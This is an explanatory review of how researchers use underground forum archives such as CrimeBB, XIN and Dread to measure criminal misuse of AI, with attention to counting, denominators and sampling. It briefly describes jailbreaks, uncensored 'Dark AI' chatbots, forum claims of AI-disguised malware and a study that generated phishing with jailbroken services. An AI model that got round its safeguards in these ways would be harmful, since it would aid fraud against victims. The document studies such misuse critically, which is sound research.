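# Studying criminal communities to measure AI misuse: methods and ethical limits

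## Criminal forums, the data taken from them and why they are used to study AI misuse

An underground forum is a discussion site whose members talk about crime or trade criminal goods and services, such as stolen card numbers, malicious software, fraud tutorials and attacks on websites. Some forums are on the ordinary web, while others can be reached only through Tor, a network that hides the location of its users and sites. For nearly two decades, criminologists and computer scientists have collected posts from these forums, and material from criminal markets and chat channels, to learn how people enter online crime, what they sell one another and how they come to trust strangers. Researchers now use the same data to study AI misuse, meaning the use of AI systems to plan or commit crimes.

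A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that makes an AI model ignore its safety rules. Dark AI refers to chatbots, such as WormGPT, that sellers advertise to criminals as free of such rules. Some people use forums to swap jailbreaks and advertise Dark AI, so reading the forums is a way to learn what offenders think of AI.

### Forums, markets and chat channels

*The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) describes the layout that most forums share. A forum is divided into boards, or sub-forums, each for one subject. A member opens a thread in a board with a title and a first post, and other members reply underneath. The first post matters more to an analyst than the replies, because its author chose to raise a new subject, while a reply may answer the opening question, respond to another reply or be off topic. Analysts therefore usually use the thread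 as their unit of analysis.

*Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) shows the scale of one Russian-English hacking forum, which it calls XIN. Its dataset, copied from 52 boards, contains 200,889 threads and 1,304,542 posts written between February 2005 and August 2025. The boards cover topics such as malware, security, auctions, job offers and entertainment, and an arbitration board has grown busier in recent years. The median thread has three posts, but the longest has 6,967 because members use it to post scrambled passwords for others to crack. A simple count of posts gives that thread as much weight as about 2,300 threads of median length.

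XIN is a closed-access forum, meaning it admits members only by invitation, vetting or payment. Mischinger and colleagues expect members of such forums to be more skilled and committed than those of open forums, where anyone can read or register for free, but their data do not test this. Many open forums also have restricted areas. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes sections for members who have paid for an upgrade or earned one through activity, and content visible only to people who have written a minimum number of posts.

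Members use pseudonyms, so they need another way to judge one another. On many forums, each account has a reputation score that rises or falls as other members award positive or negative points. Buyers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness. Researchers sometimes use it to identify important members, but Hughes and colleagues warn that some votes are attempts to manipulate the scores.

A criminal market looks more like an online shop. It has departments instead of discussion boards, and each listing shows a title, a price, usually a description, and the seller's name and rating, with buyers' feedback below. Šupa explains in *Researching online forums* that the larger markets also offer escrow, in which the site holds the buyer's payment until both sides have completed the deal. Chat channels on services such as Telegram and Discord have far less structure. Messages appear in a stream,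 several conversations may run at once, and the content can disappear quickly, whereas a forum builds up a searchable archive. Some forums also contain a market or a chat room.

Šupa uses this research to point out that, contrary to popular belief, studies have found that most content on hacking forums has nothing to do with offending. For researchers studying AI misuse, this means that a post about a chatbot on a hacking forum may concern homework or a computer game. Šupa also notes that much illicit activity takes place on publicly accessible sites, including Facebook, although many people believe that offenders gather mainly on Tor.

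### Why offenders talk where others can read

Offenders discuss crime on sites that police officers and academics can join, despite the risk, because they need to find people to work with. Few do everything themselves. One person writes malware, another rents out servers and a third turns stolen account details into cash. In *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, Lusthaus (2018) drew on interviews with former cybercriminals to ask how they cooperate, and found that collaboration was common even though secrecy and anonymity ought to make it very hard. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that reputation is perhaps the most important factor online, where people can't physically confront a partner who cheats.

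Criminals need to reach other people to build a reputation, find new customers or get help as beginners, so their marketplaces have to be easy to find. Lusthaus (2025) writes that when profit-driven cybercrime took off around the turn of the millennium, marketplaces for stolen data drew hundreds and sometimes thousands of members, and contacts and know-how spread around them. An early account published by USENIX, an association for computing research and practice, described 35 to 40 particularly active chat servers in the underground economy, "all of which are easy to find".

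Hack Forums is the largest English-language hacking forum on the ordinary web, and traders on its marketplace can choose whether to make the details of a deal public. Marjanov and colleagues (2024) found that doing so worked as a signal of trust. It helped mainly newcomers, who had no track record, and mattered less as traders built up credibility. Established traders therefore have less reason to make their deals public, and a researcher who reads only the public record will probably see more of the newcomers.

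Members also use pseudonyms and settle the details in private messages, and forum operators ban some content to avoid obvious illegality. Studies of these communities have found that members often think their risk of arrest is low as long as they take such precautions.

### From one chat log to shared archives

Later researchers usually take *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) as their starting point. The study began opportunistically. In Farrow's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, Savage, one of the co-authors, recalls that in the summer of 2006 the group set an intern to work on a large log of underground chat they had obtained. The log came from Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an older system of public chat rooms, and contained more than 13 million public messages sent under over 100,000 nicknames during seven months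 of 2006.

The log was too long to read in full, so the team labelled 3,789 randomly chosen lines by hand according to what each one offered or asked for. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the earlier 70% of those lines, tested it on the remaining 30% and then ran it over the whole log. They also searched for strings of digits that looked like payment card numbers and found 100,490 distinct ones. Of these, 87,143 passed the arithmetic check that every valid card number must pass. Passing does not prove that a bank ever issued the card, so they looked up 181 of the numbers in a company's database of stolen data and found 51% of them there. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Franklin and colleagues pointed out, the company may have been watching the same chat servers.

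They also acknowledged that the log lacked most details of actual transactions, which were in private messages they did not have, and that a person who advertised stolen data might only have meant to trick buyers into paying first.

In the years that followed, many teams built their own collections by scraping, which means automatically copying web pages and extracting their content into a database. Others used company data under non-disclosure agreements. Clayton (2020), a Cambridge computer scientist who had relied on such agreements for much of two decades, said in a talk that this did "not really look like science", because researchers could not share the data or compare results, so nobody could reproduce the field's papers.

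Hughes and colleagues describe three main archives that researchers share. The DarkNet Market Archives cover 89 markets and more than 37 forums, mostly from 2011 to 2015. AZSecure holds over 32 million posts from 51 forums, but its newest dataset dated from 2019 when they wrote. Both collections stop before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers can use only the third, CrimeBB, to answer questions about chatbots.

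CrimeBB belongs to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which Clayton and Ross Anderson founded in 2015. When Pastrana and colleagues introduced it in 2018, it contained 48 million posts from four forums, most of them from Hack Forums. By 2025 it had passed 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages (English, Russian, German, Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese), dating back to 2002. These figures come from *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, November 2025). The Centre's crawler records where a post contained an image or attachment but does not download the file.

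Access is for academic researchers, who must first complete legal paperwork meant to prevent misuse. Licensees then receive each new version of the data automatically, and must tell the Centre who is using it and what they publish (Wilson, Vu and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism*). Across all its datasets, the Centre has agreements with 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. CrimeBB is by far the most popular dataset. Pankow and colleagues counted 314 individual requests for it and 65 publications that used it.

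In the review's survey, 23.1% of respondents were dissatisfied with how long the Centre took to respond, and 32% had trouble setting up the data, which is particularly hard for social scientists with no database experience. Many of them can now skip that step by using a search tool named PostCog. The real obstacles may be larger, because the Centre was reviewing itself and only 44 people completed the survey, all of whom had already obtained access. *A decade of data sharing* (2025), the post announcing the review, lists British and European research councils among the Centre's funders and also mentions donations from Google and Meta, which both develop AI models.

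The review found that activity on the forums has declined, and there are signs that members have moved to chat channels. The Centre has followed them, collecting 14 million messages from 1,521 crime-related channels on Telegram and Discord. A fall in forum discussion of AI over time may therefore reflect members leaving the forums rather than losing interest in AI.

### How careful the research has been

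Hughes and colleagues also reviewed the research methods used in 99 articles on cybercrime communities, which they found by searching Google Scholar and following citations in both directions. They concluded that the research is often more "art" than "science", in that it is exploratory, depends on whatever data the researchers had, and is seldom designed to test a hypothesis or repeat an earlier result.

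Of the 99 articles, 96.0% covered English-language forums, and few covered forums in Russian, Arabic or Spanish. In a comparison of Russian and English posts on XIN, some topics appeared in only one of the two languages, so a study of only English posts can miss a use of AI.

Hughes and colleagues also found that 76.8% of the articles used no external verification, such as payment records or reports of arrests, to test what forum members had written. 87.9% of the articles did not report removing outliers, the extreme values that can distort an average. Outliers in this field often result from how people trade. For example, a seller who runs out of stock may raise the price to an absurd level to keep the advertisement online, and a researcher who multiplies prices by sales will then greatly overestimate that seller's revenue.

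Finally, 82 of the articles (82.8%) did not say whether an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, had approved or exempted the study. Eleven reported approval and six reported an exemption. Some of the 82 may have had approval without mentioning it, so the figure reflects what the articles reported more than what the researchers did.

These articles are mostly about older kinds of crime, but people who study AI misuse use the same sites and much the same methods. A claim that criminals are adopting AI is open to the same doubts if it rests on English-language posts that nobody checked against other evidence.

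### Forums and the other evidence on AI misuse

Forum data are useful for studying AI misuse partly because members write for each other, not in response to a researcher's questions. Posts are also dated, so a study can compare the months before and after a new model appears. New technology can also change how a forum is organized. XIN, for example, added a cryptocurrency board in 2013, about when Bitcoin became popular among cybercriminals. Forums sometimes reveal new tools early. Pankow and colleagues cite research in which forum members were discussing DarkComet, a program for controlling other people's computers, several years before official security reports covered it.

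Archives that cover a long period can also be used to check whether a supposed trend is real. Akyazi and colleagues tracked offers of ready-made criminal services on Hack Forums over time and found no evidence of growth, although many people had assumed that this trade was growing fast (their study is summarised in the Cambridge review). Claims about AI can be tested in a similar way, and several studies published in 2026 have tried to do so.

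Four other sources of evidence cover ground that forums do not:

- AI companies' account data contain the prompts that people typed and the answers they received, including those of offenders who never post anywhere.
- Police reports can connect the use of an AI tool to an identified suspect, a seized device and a particular offence.
- Victim complaints record the money lost and the harm done, whether or not the offender ever discussed the crime.
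- Laboratory tests measure what a model can do, and how much it helps a person with a given task, under controlled conditions.

These sources seldom capture how offenders talk about AI among themselves, including what they will pay for a chatbot, which jailbreaks they recommend, and whether they complain that a tool does not work.

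## What a forum post can and cannot measure

A forum post is direct evidence that an account published certain words on a certain date. Claims about AI misuse usually concern behavior or harm beyond the post, such as how many offenders use chatbots or how much money victims lose. The table below lists the steps from talk to harm and the evidence needed to establish each one.

### From talk to harm

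| Step | Evidence that would show it | Why the next step does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A post that names an AI tool | The author may be passing on news or complaining |
| Interest | Questions, requests for access, long discussions | People ask about tools they never obtain |
| Trial | Prompts, outputs or a description of an attempt | The attempt may have failed |
| Reported success | A member's account of a good result | Someone with a method that works may keep it private |
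| Offer for sale | A listing with a product, a price and a contact | The product may not work, or nobody may buy it |
| Verified use | Provider records or a seized device that tie the tool to an offence | A bank or a spam filter may have stopped the attempt |
| Victim | A complaint or investigation that ties a loss to the offence | The crime might have succeeded without AI |

Members need not follow this order. One person can sell a tool without ever testing it, and another can use a chatbot for fraud and never mention it. The early steps do resemble the sociologist Everett Rogers's model of how innovations spread, in which a person learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, uses it, and then confirms or reverses the decision. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) drew most of their codes for forum threads from those five stages in *What hackers talk about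 when they talk about AI*.

Forum members mention AI for many reasons. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed 97,895 CrimeBB threads that matched AI-related search words. Some members feared for their programming jobs, and others complained that chatbots were writing posts on the forum. Talk of Dark AI showed real interest but consisted mostly of requests for free access and speculation about the future. The researchers state that they were studying perceptions and discussion, not whether anyone had committed a crime with AI.

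Posts about trying AI tools need close reading. One forum member in that study asked ChatGPT for a script to fetch email from a server and reported that it worked first time, but the quoted post does not connect the script with an offence. Another explained how to disguise malware with the help of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and wrote that the result "should" get past Microsoft's antivirus program, which is a prediction, not a test result.

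Even a sincere report of success can be wrong. Hughes, Collier and Thomas cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more productive, but took 19% longer with them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the result still shows how badly people can judge their own gains. Forum members may also keep their best methods to themselves because, as Dupont and colleagues point out, knowledge has competitive value among offenders. A thread may therefore contain only what everyone already knows.

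An advertisement shows that someone wants to sell a tool, but not that the tool works. On the forum Exploit.in, Dupont and colleagues found a seller offering an automated caller that would supposedly talk to victims "exactly like a real person". The security company Sophos collected advertisements for AI-enabled malware and tools from criminal markets, and said its researchers had not validated the claimed capabilities.

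Researchers can go further by trying the product. Hughes, Collier and Thomas describe how, in 2023, Lin and colleagues gained access to jailbroken chatbot services, used them to produce malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, and tested the emails and websites on people recruited through an online task marketplace. Such a test shows what a product can do, but not whether a customer has ever used it against anyone.

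Victim statistics can also be counts of mentions, although they seem to be much firmer evidence than forum posts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and classed 22,364 (2.2%) of them as AI-related. These complaints account for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. Shadow AI Watch quotes an FBI statement that the bureau identifies them from what complainants say and the keywords they use. The FBI added that the true number could be higher, since a victim may not recognize a cloned voice. It could also be lower, because some victims may blame AI for a scam that a person ran by hand.

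### What to count

The same data give very different totals depending on what is counted. The dataset that Dupont and colleagues used contains 163 threads, 2,264 messages and 1,661 contributors, and none of these is the number of offenders who use AI.

A count of posts measures the volume of discussion, but a few talkative members can dominate it. On Dread, the forum discussed below, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments.

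Researchers usually count threads, which keeps replies in context, but a single thread can mix very different material. Hughes, Collier and Thomas included a whole thread if one post in it matched a search word, so a long discussion with one passing reference to AI counts as much as a thread entirely about AI. Dupont and colleagues rated 31.9% of their threads as highly expert, but they warn that novices and experts may post in the same thread, so this figure does not measure the share of participants who were experts.

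The number of accounts is the closest measure of the number of people, though one person may run several accounts. Counting only the accounts that post also leaves out lurkers, who read but do not post.

Listings are the natural unit for studying what is on sale. Hughes and colleagues note in their 2024 review of research methods that listings are also easier to analyse than free discussion. But different sellers may offer much the same thing. The 212 services that Lin and colleagues examined ran on only eight underlying systems, so counting listings would greatly exaggerate how varied the technology is.

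### What to divide by

A count also needs a denominator, the total to compare it against. Jardine (2018) points out in *Mind the denominator* that analysts routinely divide ordinary crime figures by population, while many cybersecurity figures are raw counts. Raw counts can distort trends, often making security look worse than it is. A USENIX column (2015) summarized Jardine's argument more bluntly: counts of events per unit of time "will, and must, mislead".

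When a word's count rises on a forum, the usual cause is that people are posting more overall. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) describes forum activity around the closure of two large criminal markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, in the summer of 2017. Posting on forums about each market peaked on the day that market closed. A week after Hansa's closure, two discussion groups about a rival, Dream Market, were at their busiest, which suggests that users had moved there. The topics of discussion also changed, but less than the volume did. Anyone counting a common word in the Dream Market groups that week would probably have found a surge, even if members were no more interested in the subject than before.

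The remedy is to divide each count by the total for the same unit, boards and months. AI posts are then reported as a share of all posts, or accounts that mention AI as a share of all accounts that posted. Shares can still mislead, because the AI share rises if members with other interests leave for Telegram, even when nobody has written more about AI.

A decline in discussion is just as hard to interpret. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that talk about using AI to mass-produce web articles peaked early and then declined. They argue that the methods may have started to work well, leaving members with less to discuss. If so, use rose while discussion fell.

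### Nine fraud communities on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) publish enough figures in *All the Pieces Matter!* for readers to test these points. They studied Dread, a large English-language forum on Tor that works like Reddit and is divided into communities such as /d/hacking. They listed the 20 communities that members of /d/Fraud mentioned most, then removed general discussion areas, markets' official channels and communities with fewer than 100 posts. This left nine communities, including /d/Fraud itself.

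The team collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, written by 50,761 accounts. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. To find discussion of AI, they searched for 32 terms, including the names of mainstream models and Dark AI products, and words such as "deepfake". They found at least one of these terms in 1,102 items (271 posts and 831 comments), or 0.30% of the collection.

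| Stage and communities | Posts and comments | AI items | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills (/d/hacking) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data (/d/Carding, /d/skimmers) | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Techniques (/d/Fraud, /d/Refunds) | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities (/d/FakeID, /d/Forgeries) | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out fraud (/d/Banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money (/d/Laundromat) | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

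These figures show that members seldom used the 32 terms in discussion, and that members of /d/hacking used them far more than members of the other communities. /d/hacking has 85 times as many AI items as /d/Banks and /d/Laundromat combined (682 against 8), but it is also much busier. As a share of all items, its AI items are about 23 times as common as theirs.

Sundriyal and colleagues see a divide between three "upstream" stages, where members share tools, data and techniques, and three "downstream" stages that are closer to the crime itself. They report that 86% of AI items are upstream, but their own counts give 97%. The upstream stages also hold 91% of all posts and comments, so most AI items would be there even if AI were equally common in both groups. Without /d/hacking, AI items make up 0.14% of upstream posts and comments and 0.11% of downstream ones, so nearly all of the divide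 comes from that one community.

They also write that AI "saturates" the knowledge-building communities. The 1.04% in /d/hacking is low partly because it includes almost five years before ChatGPT. If members had posted at an even pace, the share since ChatGPT's release would be about 2.6%, which is still far from saturation.

These counts do not measure how much criminals use AI. A match means that somebody typed a term, and keyword searches miss some relevant posts and pick up irrelevant ones. Sundriyal and colleagues did not sort the 1,102 items into news, questions, trials and offers. They also do not say how many accounts wrote them, so a small group of enthusiasts could have written many of them. A fraudster who writes every message to victims with a chatbot is not counted unless they mention it on Dread. The researchers accept that their data cannot explain why the downstream communities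 say so little about AI.

The study's reply counts offer some evidence of interest. After ChatGPT's release, posts with an AI term in the stolen-data communities received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, though only 29 posts contained an AI term. In /d/hacking, where AI was a more familiar subject, the researchers found no significant difference.

Their estimate of delay is much weaker. The first AI item in /d/Banks dates from May 2024 and the first in /d/Laundromat from February 2025, 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest these gaps as a preliminary estimate of how long AI takes to spread from upstream discussion to operational fraud. But the two communities had only three and five such items, so the date of the first one depends heavily on chance.

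### Recalculating the twenty-fold rise

Sundriyal and colleagues report that monthly AI mentions rose 20.3-fold after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They counted 83 items in the 58 months before the release and 1,019 in a period afterwards that they give as 35 months:

- Before: 83 ÷ 58 = 1.43 items a month
- After: 1,019 ÷ 35 = 29.1 items a month
- Rise: 29.1 ÷ 1.43 = 20.3

February 2018 to November 2022 is 58 months, and December 2022 to January 2026 is 38. Dividing the later period's items by 38 gives 26.8 a month, an 18.7-fold rise over the earlier period. The same correction reduces the reported 79-fold rise in /d/hacking to 73-fold. Each figure is about 8% lower than reported, but the rise is still steep.

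An outage may explain the three missing months. Dread went offline in late November 2022 and was still down in mid-February, according to Flashpoint's *Give Me Libre or Give Me Dread* (2023). Both *The return of Dread* and DNStats' *Dread Forum is back online* (2023) date the relaunch to 6 March 2023. Leaving out December, January and February would give 35 months. This is an inference, because Sundriyal and colleagues do not explain the figure and report no extended silences. If they left out months when the site was down, they should also have left out any such months in the earlier period. Flashpoint mentions sustained downtime in 2022 before the November shutdown. A shorter earlier period would raise the starting rate and make the increase smaller.

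The outage also means that Dread has no record of the first reactions to ChatGPT. On the forums that Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied, mentions of ChatGPT jumped just after its release.

Some of the increase comes from the search terms. "ChatGPT" accounts for 375 matches, and nobody on the forum could have used the name before the product existed. Without those, at least 644 matches remain from after the release, and their monthly rate is still about 12 times the earlier one.

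The 20-fold figure compares items per month, not shares of all posts and comments, and this missing denominator matters more than the three months. Monthly activity in the nine communities ranged from roughly 250 to 7,500 posts and comments. If AI items made up a constant 0.30% of that activity, the quietest month would have about one AI item and the busiest about 22.

Sundriyal and colleagues do not give the total number of posts and comments before and after the release, so a reader cannot calculate how much the AI share changed. If half of all posts and comments came after the release, the AI share rose about 12-fold, and if two-thirds did, it rose about 6-fold. A busier forum could explain the whole increase only if 92.5% of all posts and comments came after the release.

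The one relevant total in the study makes it unlikely that more posting overall explains the increase in AI items. About 7,000 of the 17,690 posts in the stolen-data communities came after the release, which works out at roughly 184 posts a month both before and after. AI items in these communities rose from 6 before the release to 90 after it, about a 23-fold increase in the monthly rate. Six is a small starting count, and the number of comments may have changed differently from the number of posts. The same calculation for /d/hacking, which has most of the AI items, would need its monthly totals.

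## Choosing communities and judging whom they represent

Opinion pollsters usually start from a list, such as an electoral register. They draw names at random, so they know each person's chance of selection and can calculate a margin of error. Nobody has such a list of cybercriminals. Police records cover only the few people police have found. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch study covering 2000 to 2012 that included 1,144,740 adults suspected of traditional crimes but only 870 suspected of cybercrimes.

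Surveys reach other people, but often not the ones researchers need to study. Nine of the 23 studies that Edwards and colleagues assessed had surveyed students or other young people, whose offences could be as minor as guessing someone's Facebook password. In 2018 Hyslip and Holt had something close to a list of the people they wanted to study, and contacted 59,009 account holders at booters, websites that knock other computers offline for a fee. Only 821 (1.4%) answered even part of the survey. Their answers are also hard to trust, because when they rated their own skill from 1 to 10, they chose 10 most often and 1 next most often.

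Forum researchers collect what members have already written, so they do not need anyone to reply. But they select sites rather than individual offenders. A study's sampling frame is the set of sites, sections and dates it could have drawn data from. Collecting more posts from the same frame reduces the effect of chance, but still leaves out people who were never on those sites.

### How researchers pick sites

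Many researchers choose the biggest or best-known sites. Rapid7, a security company, tracked sales of access to hacked networks in 2025 on five forums that it considered central to the trade: Exploit, BreachForums, XSS, DarkForums and RAMP. This approach captures a lot of activity with relatively little effort, but leaves out small specialist communities.

Another method, called snowball sampling, is to start from one community and follow its links to others. Sundriyal and colleagues used it to study fraud on Dread. They started from /d/Fraud because it was busy and its rules limited it to financial fraud involving computers, and they added communities that its members often named. They followed links for only one step, so the sample excluded any community that members of /d/Fraud seldom named, however many fraudsters used it. Their search was also case-sensitive and would have missed a name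 typed with the wrong capitals.

Researchers often choose communities by language as a default, and most studies use English-language forums. Researchers who want to study another language have to find a suitable site, gain access to it and translate what they collect.

The easiest option is to use an existing archive, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas did when they searched CrimeBB for discussion of AI. This saves years of scraping, but it limits the study's sampling frame to the communities already collected. Mischinger and colleagues write that as of 2025 CrimeBB contained only open forums, most of them in English. Searches of CrimeBB therefore could not have found discussions on closed forums.

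### What a closed Russian-English forum adds

XIN partly fills that gap. Mischinger and colleagues believe it is the largest dataset from a closed-access hacking forum that researchers can obtain. From July 2020 to August 2025, they copied its 1.3 million posts through a single account, slowly enough to avoid a ban. A language-detection program labelled 72.4% of the posts as Russian and 14.4% as English.

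The dataset shows how trade came to dominate a forum of vetted members. In 2010 the busiest boards included general chat, malware, and security and hacking. In 2023, 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the five busiest boards were all for auctions, buying and selling, or settling disputes. The forum added its auction board in 2014 and, in 2020, a board for finding investors and partners. Mischinger and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that cybercrime has become an industry in which people buy the parts of an attack instead of building them.

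Something similar happened on Hack Forums, which is open, so closed access does not explain the shift. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, describes how the forum moved away from technical subjects towards get-rich-quick schemes, currency trading and fraud. XIN adds a long record of vetted, mostly Russian-speaking members trading and arguing over deals. Nobody has yet compared this record systematically with an open forum, so we cannot tell from it how much studies of open forums get wrong.

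Such a comparison would be difficult to interpret anyway. XIN differs from Hack Forums in both its entry rules and its main language, and either could explain a difference between them. Comparing languages within XIN avoids part of this problem, because everyone there passed through the same entry process. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, did this with an earlier copy of the forum:

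1. They took the title and first post of each thread, split the text into paragraphs and translated the Russian ones into English.
2. A program converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and another grouped paragraphs with similar meanings into topics. They ran the grouping separately for each language.
3. They extracted 20 keywords for each topic and measured how closely the keywords of every English topic matched those of every Russian one. Four experts rated a sample of pairs to decide how close a match had to be.
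4. They called a topic unique to one language if nothing in the other language was related to it.

A comparison of Russian and English paragraphs found topics unique to each language, which it called "pockets of knowledge". Some of the Russian ones may be a product of the method. A topic needed at least 24 paragraphs to count, and there were 653,497 Russian paragraphs but only 167,766 English ones. If both groups were equally interested in a subject, 80 Russian paragraphs about it would correspond to about 21 English ones, which is too few to count, so the subject would seem to be exclusively Russian. The imbalance does not explain topics found only in English, because the larger Russian sample made it easier for a topic to reach 24 paragraphs in Russian.

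Even members of XIN cannot see everything on it. One board admits only people whom other members have vouched for and voted for. Elsewhere, some posts are hidden from accounts that have not posted enough, but these make up only about 0.5% of the dataset. The researchers never posted, so they could not enter the restricted board or measure its contents.

### Silent members, prolific members and beginners

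According to XIN's website, the forum had about 85,000 registered members at the time of the earlier copy. About 34,000 had written at least one post in the dataset, and about 25,000 had started a thread. So roughly 60% of members had no posts in the dataset, and the language comparison, which used only posts that opened a thread, covered 29% of members. Some of the accounts without posts may be abandoned or duplicates. Others may belong to people who use techniques they read about on the forum but never post.

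Stolen forum databases sometimes reveal members who never post, but totals drawn from them can include people who never joined. After a rival published the data of a BreachForums site in December 2026, Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* counted about 711,000 different email addresses, which belonged to registered users and to people whose details appeared in posts and private messages. Many people in the second group are probably victims, since the forum trades in stolen data, so the figure is not a count of members, let alone offenders.

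Among those who do post, a minority write much of the content. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments. Sundriyal and colleagues selected these 4,468 accounts, which they called "bridgers", because they had posted in at least three of the six stages of fraud, not because they had posted the most. This definition still excludes anyone who wrote fewer than three items. The bridgers wrote about 40 items each on average, compared with about four for everyone else.

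A direct measure also shows concentration, with the most active 10% of authors writing 62.5% of the content in the communities devoted to fraud techniques and 45.8% in /d/Banks. The median account outside the group of bridgers was active for less than a day, and some of these short-lived accounts may be throwaways belonging to regular members, so concentration among people could be even higher.

If researchers pick posts at random from the Dread data, almost half will come from the bridgers, and the sample will describe the forum's conversation better than its membership. To describe the membership, they can pick accounts at random and take one post from each, or limit how many posts any account contributes, though neither method includes lurkers.

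Skill is even harder to sample, since researchers cannot observe it directly. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey that gave simple tests of IT knowledge to users of two Russian forums with different reputations, but a researcher who only reads posts cannot test anyone. Researchers usually rely on the forum's reputation instead. *Assessing the Aftermath* calls Hack Forums a hub for low-level cybercrime, and adds that most of its users are not provably involved in any crime. Exploit.in, XSS and RAMP, by contrast, admit people by invitation or after vetting.

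Researchers can unintentionally lose part of this range. Dupont and colleagues describe their data source as covering everything from beginner sites such as Hack Forums to elite communities, but Hack Forums is not among the 21 forums in their final sample. One reason may be that they excluded discussions of using AI to make sexual images, which they said came mainly from low-level hacking forums. Beginners still appear in the sample, and the researchers rated 39.9% of the threads as low-level, the largest of their three groups. That share might have been higher with Hack Forums included.

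### Company data and academic archives

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare, a threat intelligence firm that monitors criminal sites and sells what it learns to defenders. They argue that even the best-funded universities could not match Flare's coverage. The table compares Flare's coverage with the two academic datasets that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares, and with the Centre's chat collection.

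| | Flare, November 2025 | Cambridge collections, 2025 | XIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 170, plus 29 marketplaces | 40 (CrimeBB) | 1 |
| Chat channels | More than 87,000 on Telegram | 1,521 on Telegram and Discord | None |
| Closed-access forums | Several, including Exploit.in | None in CrimeBB | The whole dataset |
| Start of the record | Collection began in 2017 | Posts from 2002 | Posts from 2005 |
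| Access for other researchers | Through the company | Academic licence | Academic licence |

Flare was collecting about 150,000 forum and marketplace posts a day, but a study that uses its data may cover much less. Dupont and colleagues asked Flare's generative AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. It returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 (1.3%) after checking relevance and applying their exclusions. XSS, BreachForums, Dread and Exploit.in supplied 126 of the 163. None came from the 87,000 Telegram channels that Flare covered.

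That gap matters because people use chat channels and forums for different purposes. *Assessing the Aftermath* explains, for example, that many booter operators run their own channels to advertise successful attacks, post updates and help customers. The paper uses chat data as well as 1,704 posts about booters by 714 Hack Forums users. A study of AI tools that reads only the forums may see the advertisements and miss the conversations with customers. Discord is even harder to judge because the description of Flare's coverage does not mention it and the Cambridge collection is small by comparison.

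Flare offers wider coverage but makes the study harder to reproduce. Another team would need access to Flare's platform to repeat the search, and the same question could return different results if the company has since changed the AI model or added older posts to the database. Dupont and colleagues published the question, the dates, the exclusions and the names of the 21 forums, so readers can judge the sampling frame even if they can't rerun the search. They acknowledge that the tool may have missed relevant threads, especially ones that used slang in languages other than English. One of the three authors also works for Flare.

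A second academic team can obtain the same CrimeBB or XIN posts under licence and check the first team's work. Sundriyal and colleagues, however, have withheld their Dread data to prevent misuse and will consider replication requests case by case. A careful study could use a company's data to look for activity in places the archives do not cover, and an archive for the counts that others need to check.

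### Seizures, closures and broken time series

Police seizures change the sampling frame during a study. In 2025 police seized XSS, a forum with more than 50,000 members, and arrested its alleged administrator in Kyiv. The suspect allegedly earned more than €7 million by holding payments for other criminals until their deals were complete. The forum has since reappeared, but members trust it less, according to SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026).

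BreachForums has split repeatedly. KELA, another threat intelligence firm, traces the latest contest to October 2025, when the FBI seized the forum's domains. Several groups then launched successors, and two of the people behind them parted ways in May 2026. On 29 November 2026, one successor, called Breached, hacked another that was using the BreachForums name. *BreachForums gehackt* (Frank, 2026) reports that the operators of Breached consider their site the legitimate heir and call the other a clone. A researcher extending a BreachForums data series into 2026 has to decide which of these sites, if any, is the same community.

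Some members look for an established alternative instead. DarkOwl's *2025*, the company's review of that year, names DarkForums as the front runner among the sites people turned to, but adds that it had already changed managers and suffered outages. Others may give up on forums. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the hacking group ShinyHunters declared "forums are over" and that such groups now work mainly through Telegram and temporary sites. The fight over the BreachForums name suggests that many people still want a forum.

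These movements are hard to follow. *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) reports figures from the security company Check Point. Weekly posts by initial access brokers, who sell ways into hacked networks, averaged 471 before the XSS seizure and 339 afterwards, a fall of 28%. The data breaches and leaks that Check Point observed rose from an average of 273 a month before April 2025 to 315 a month from then on. The two measures cover different activities and use different cut-off dates, so they do not show whether the seizure increased or reduced crime. Brokers may have moved to private channels, but Check Point's data cannot confirm this. A rise on one forum after a fall on another also does not prove that the same people moved.

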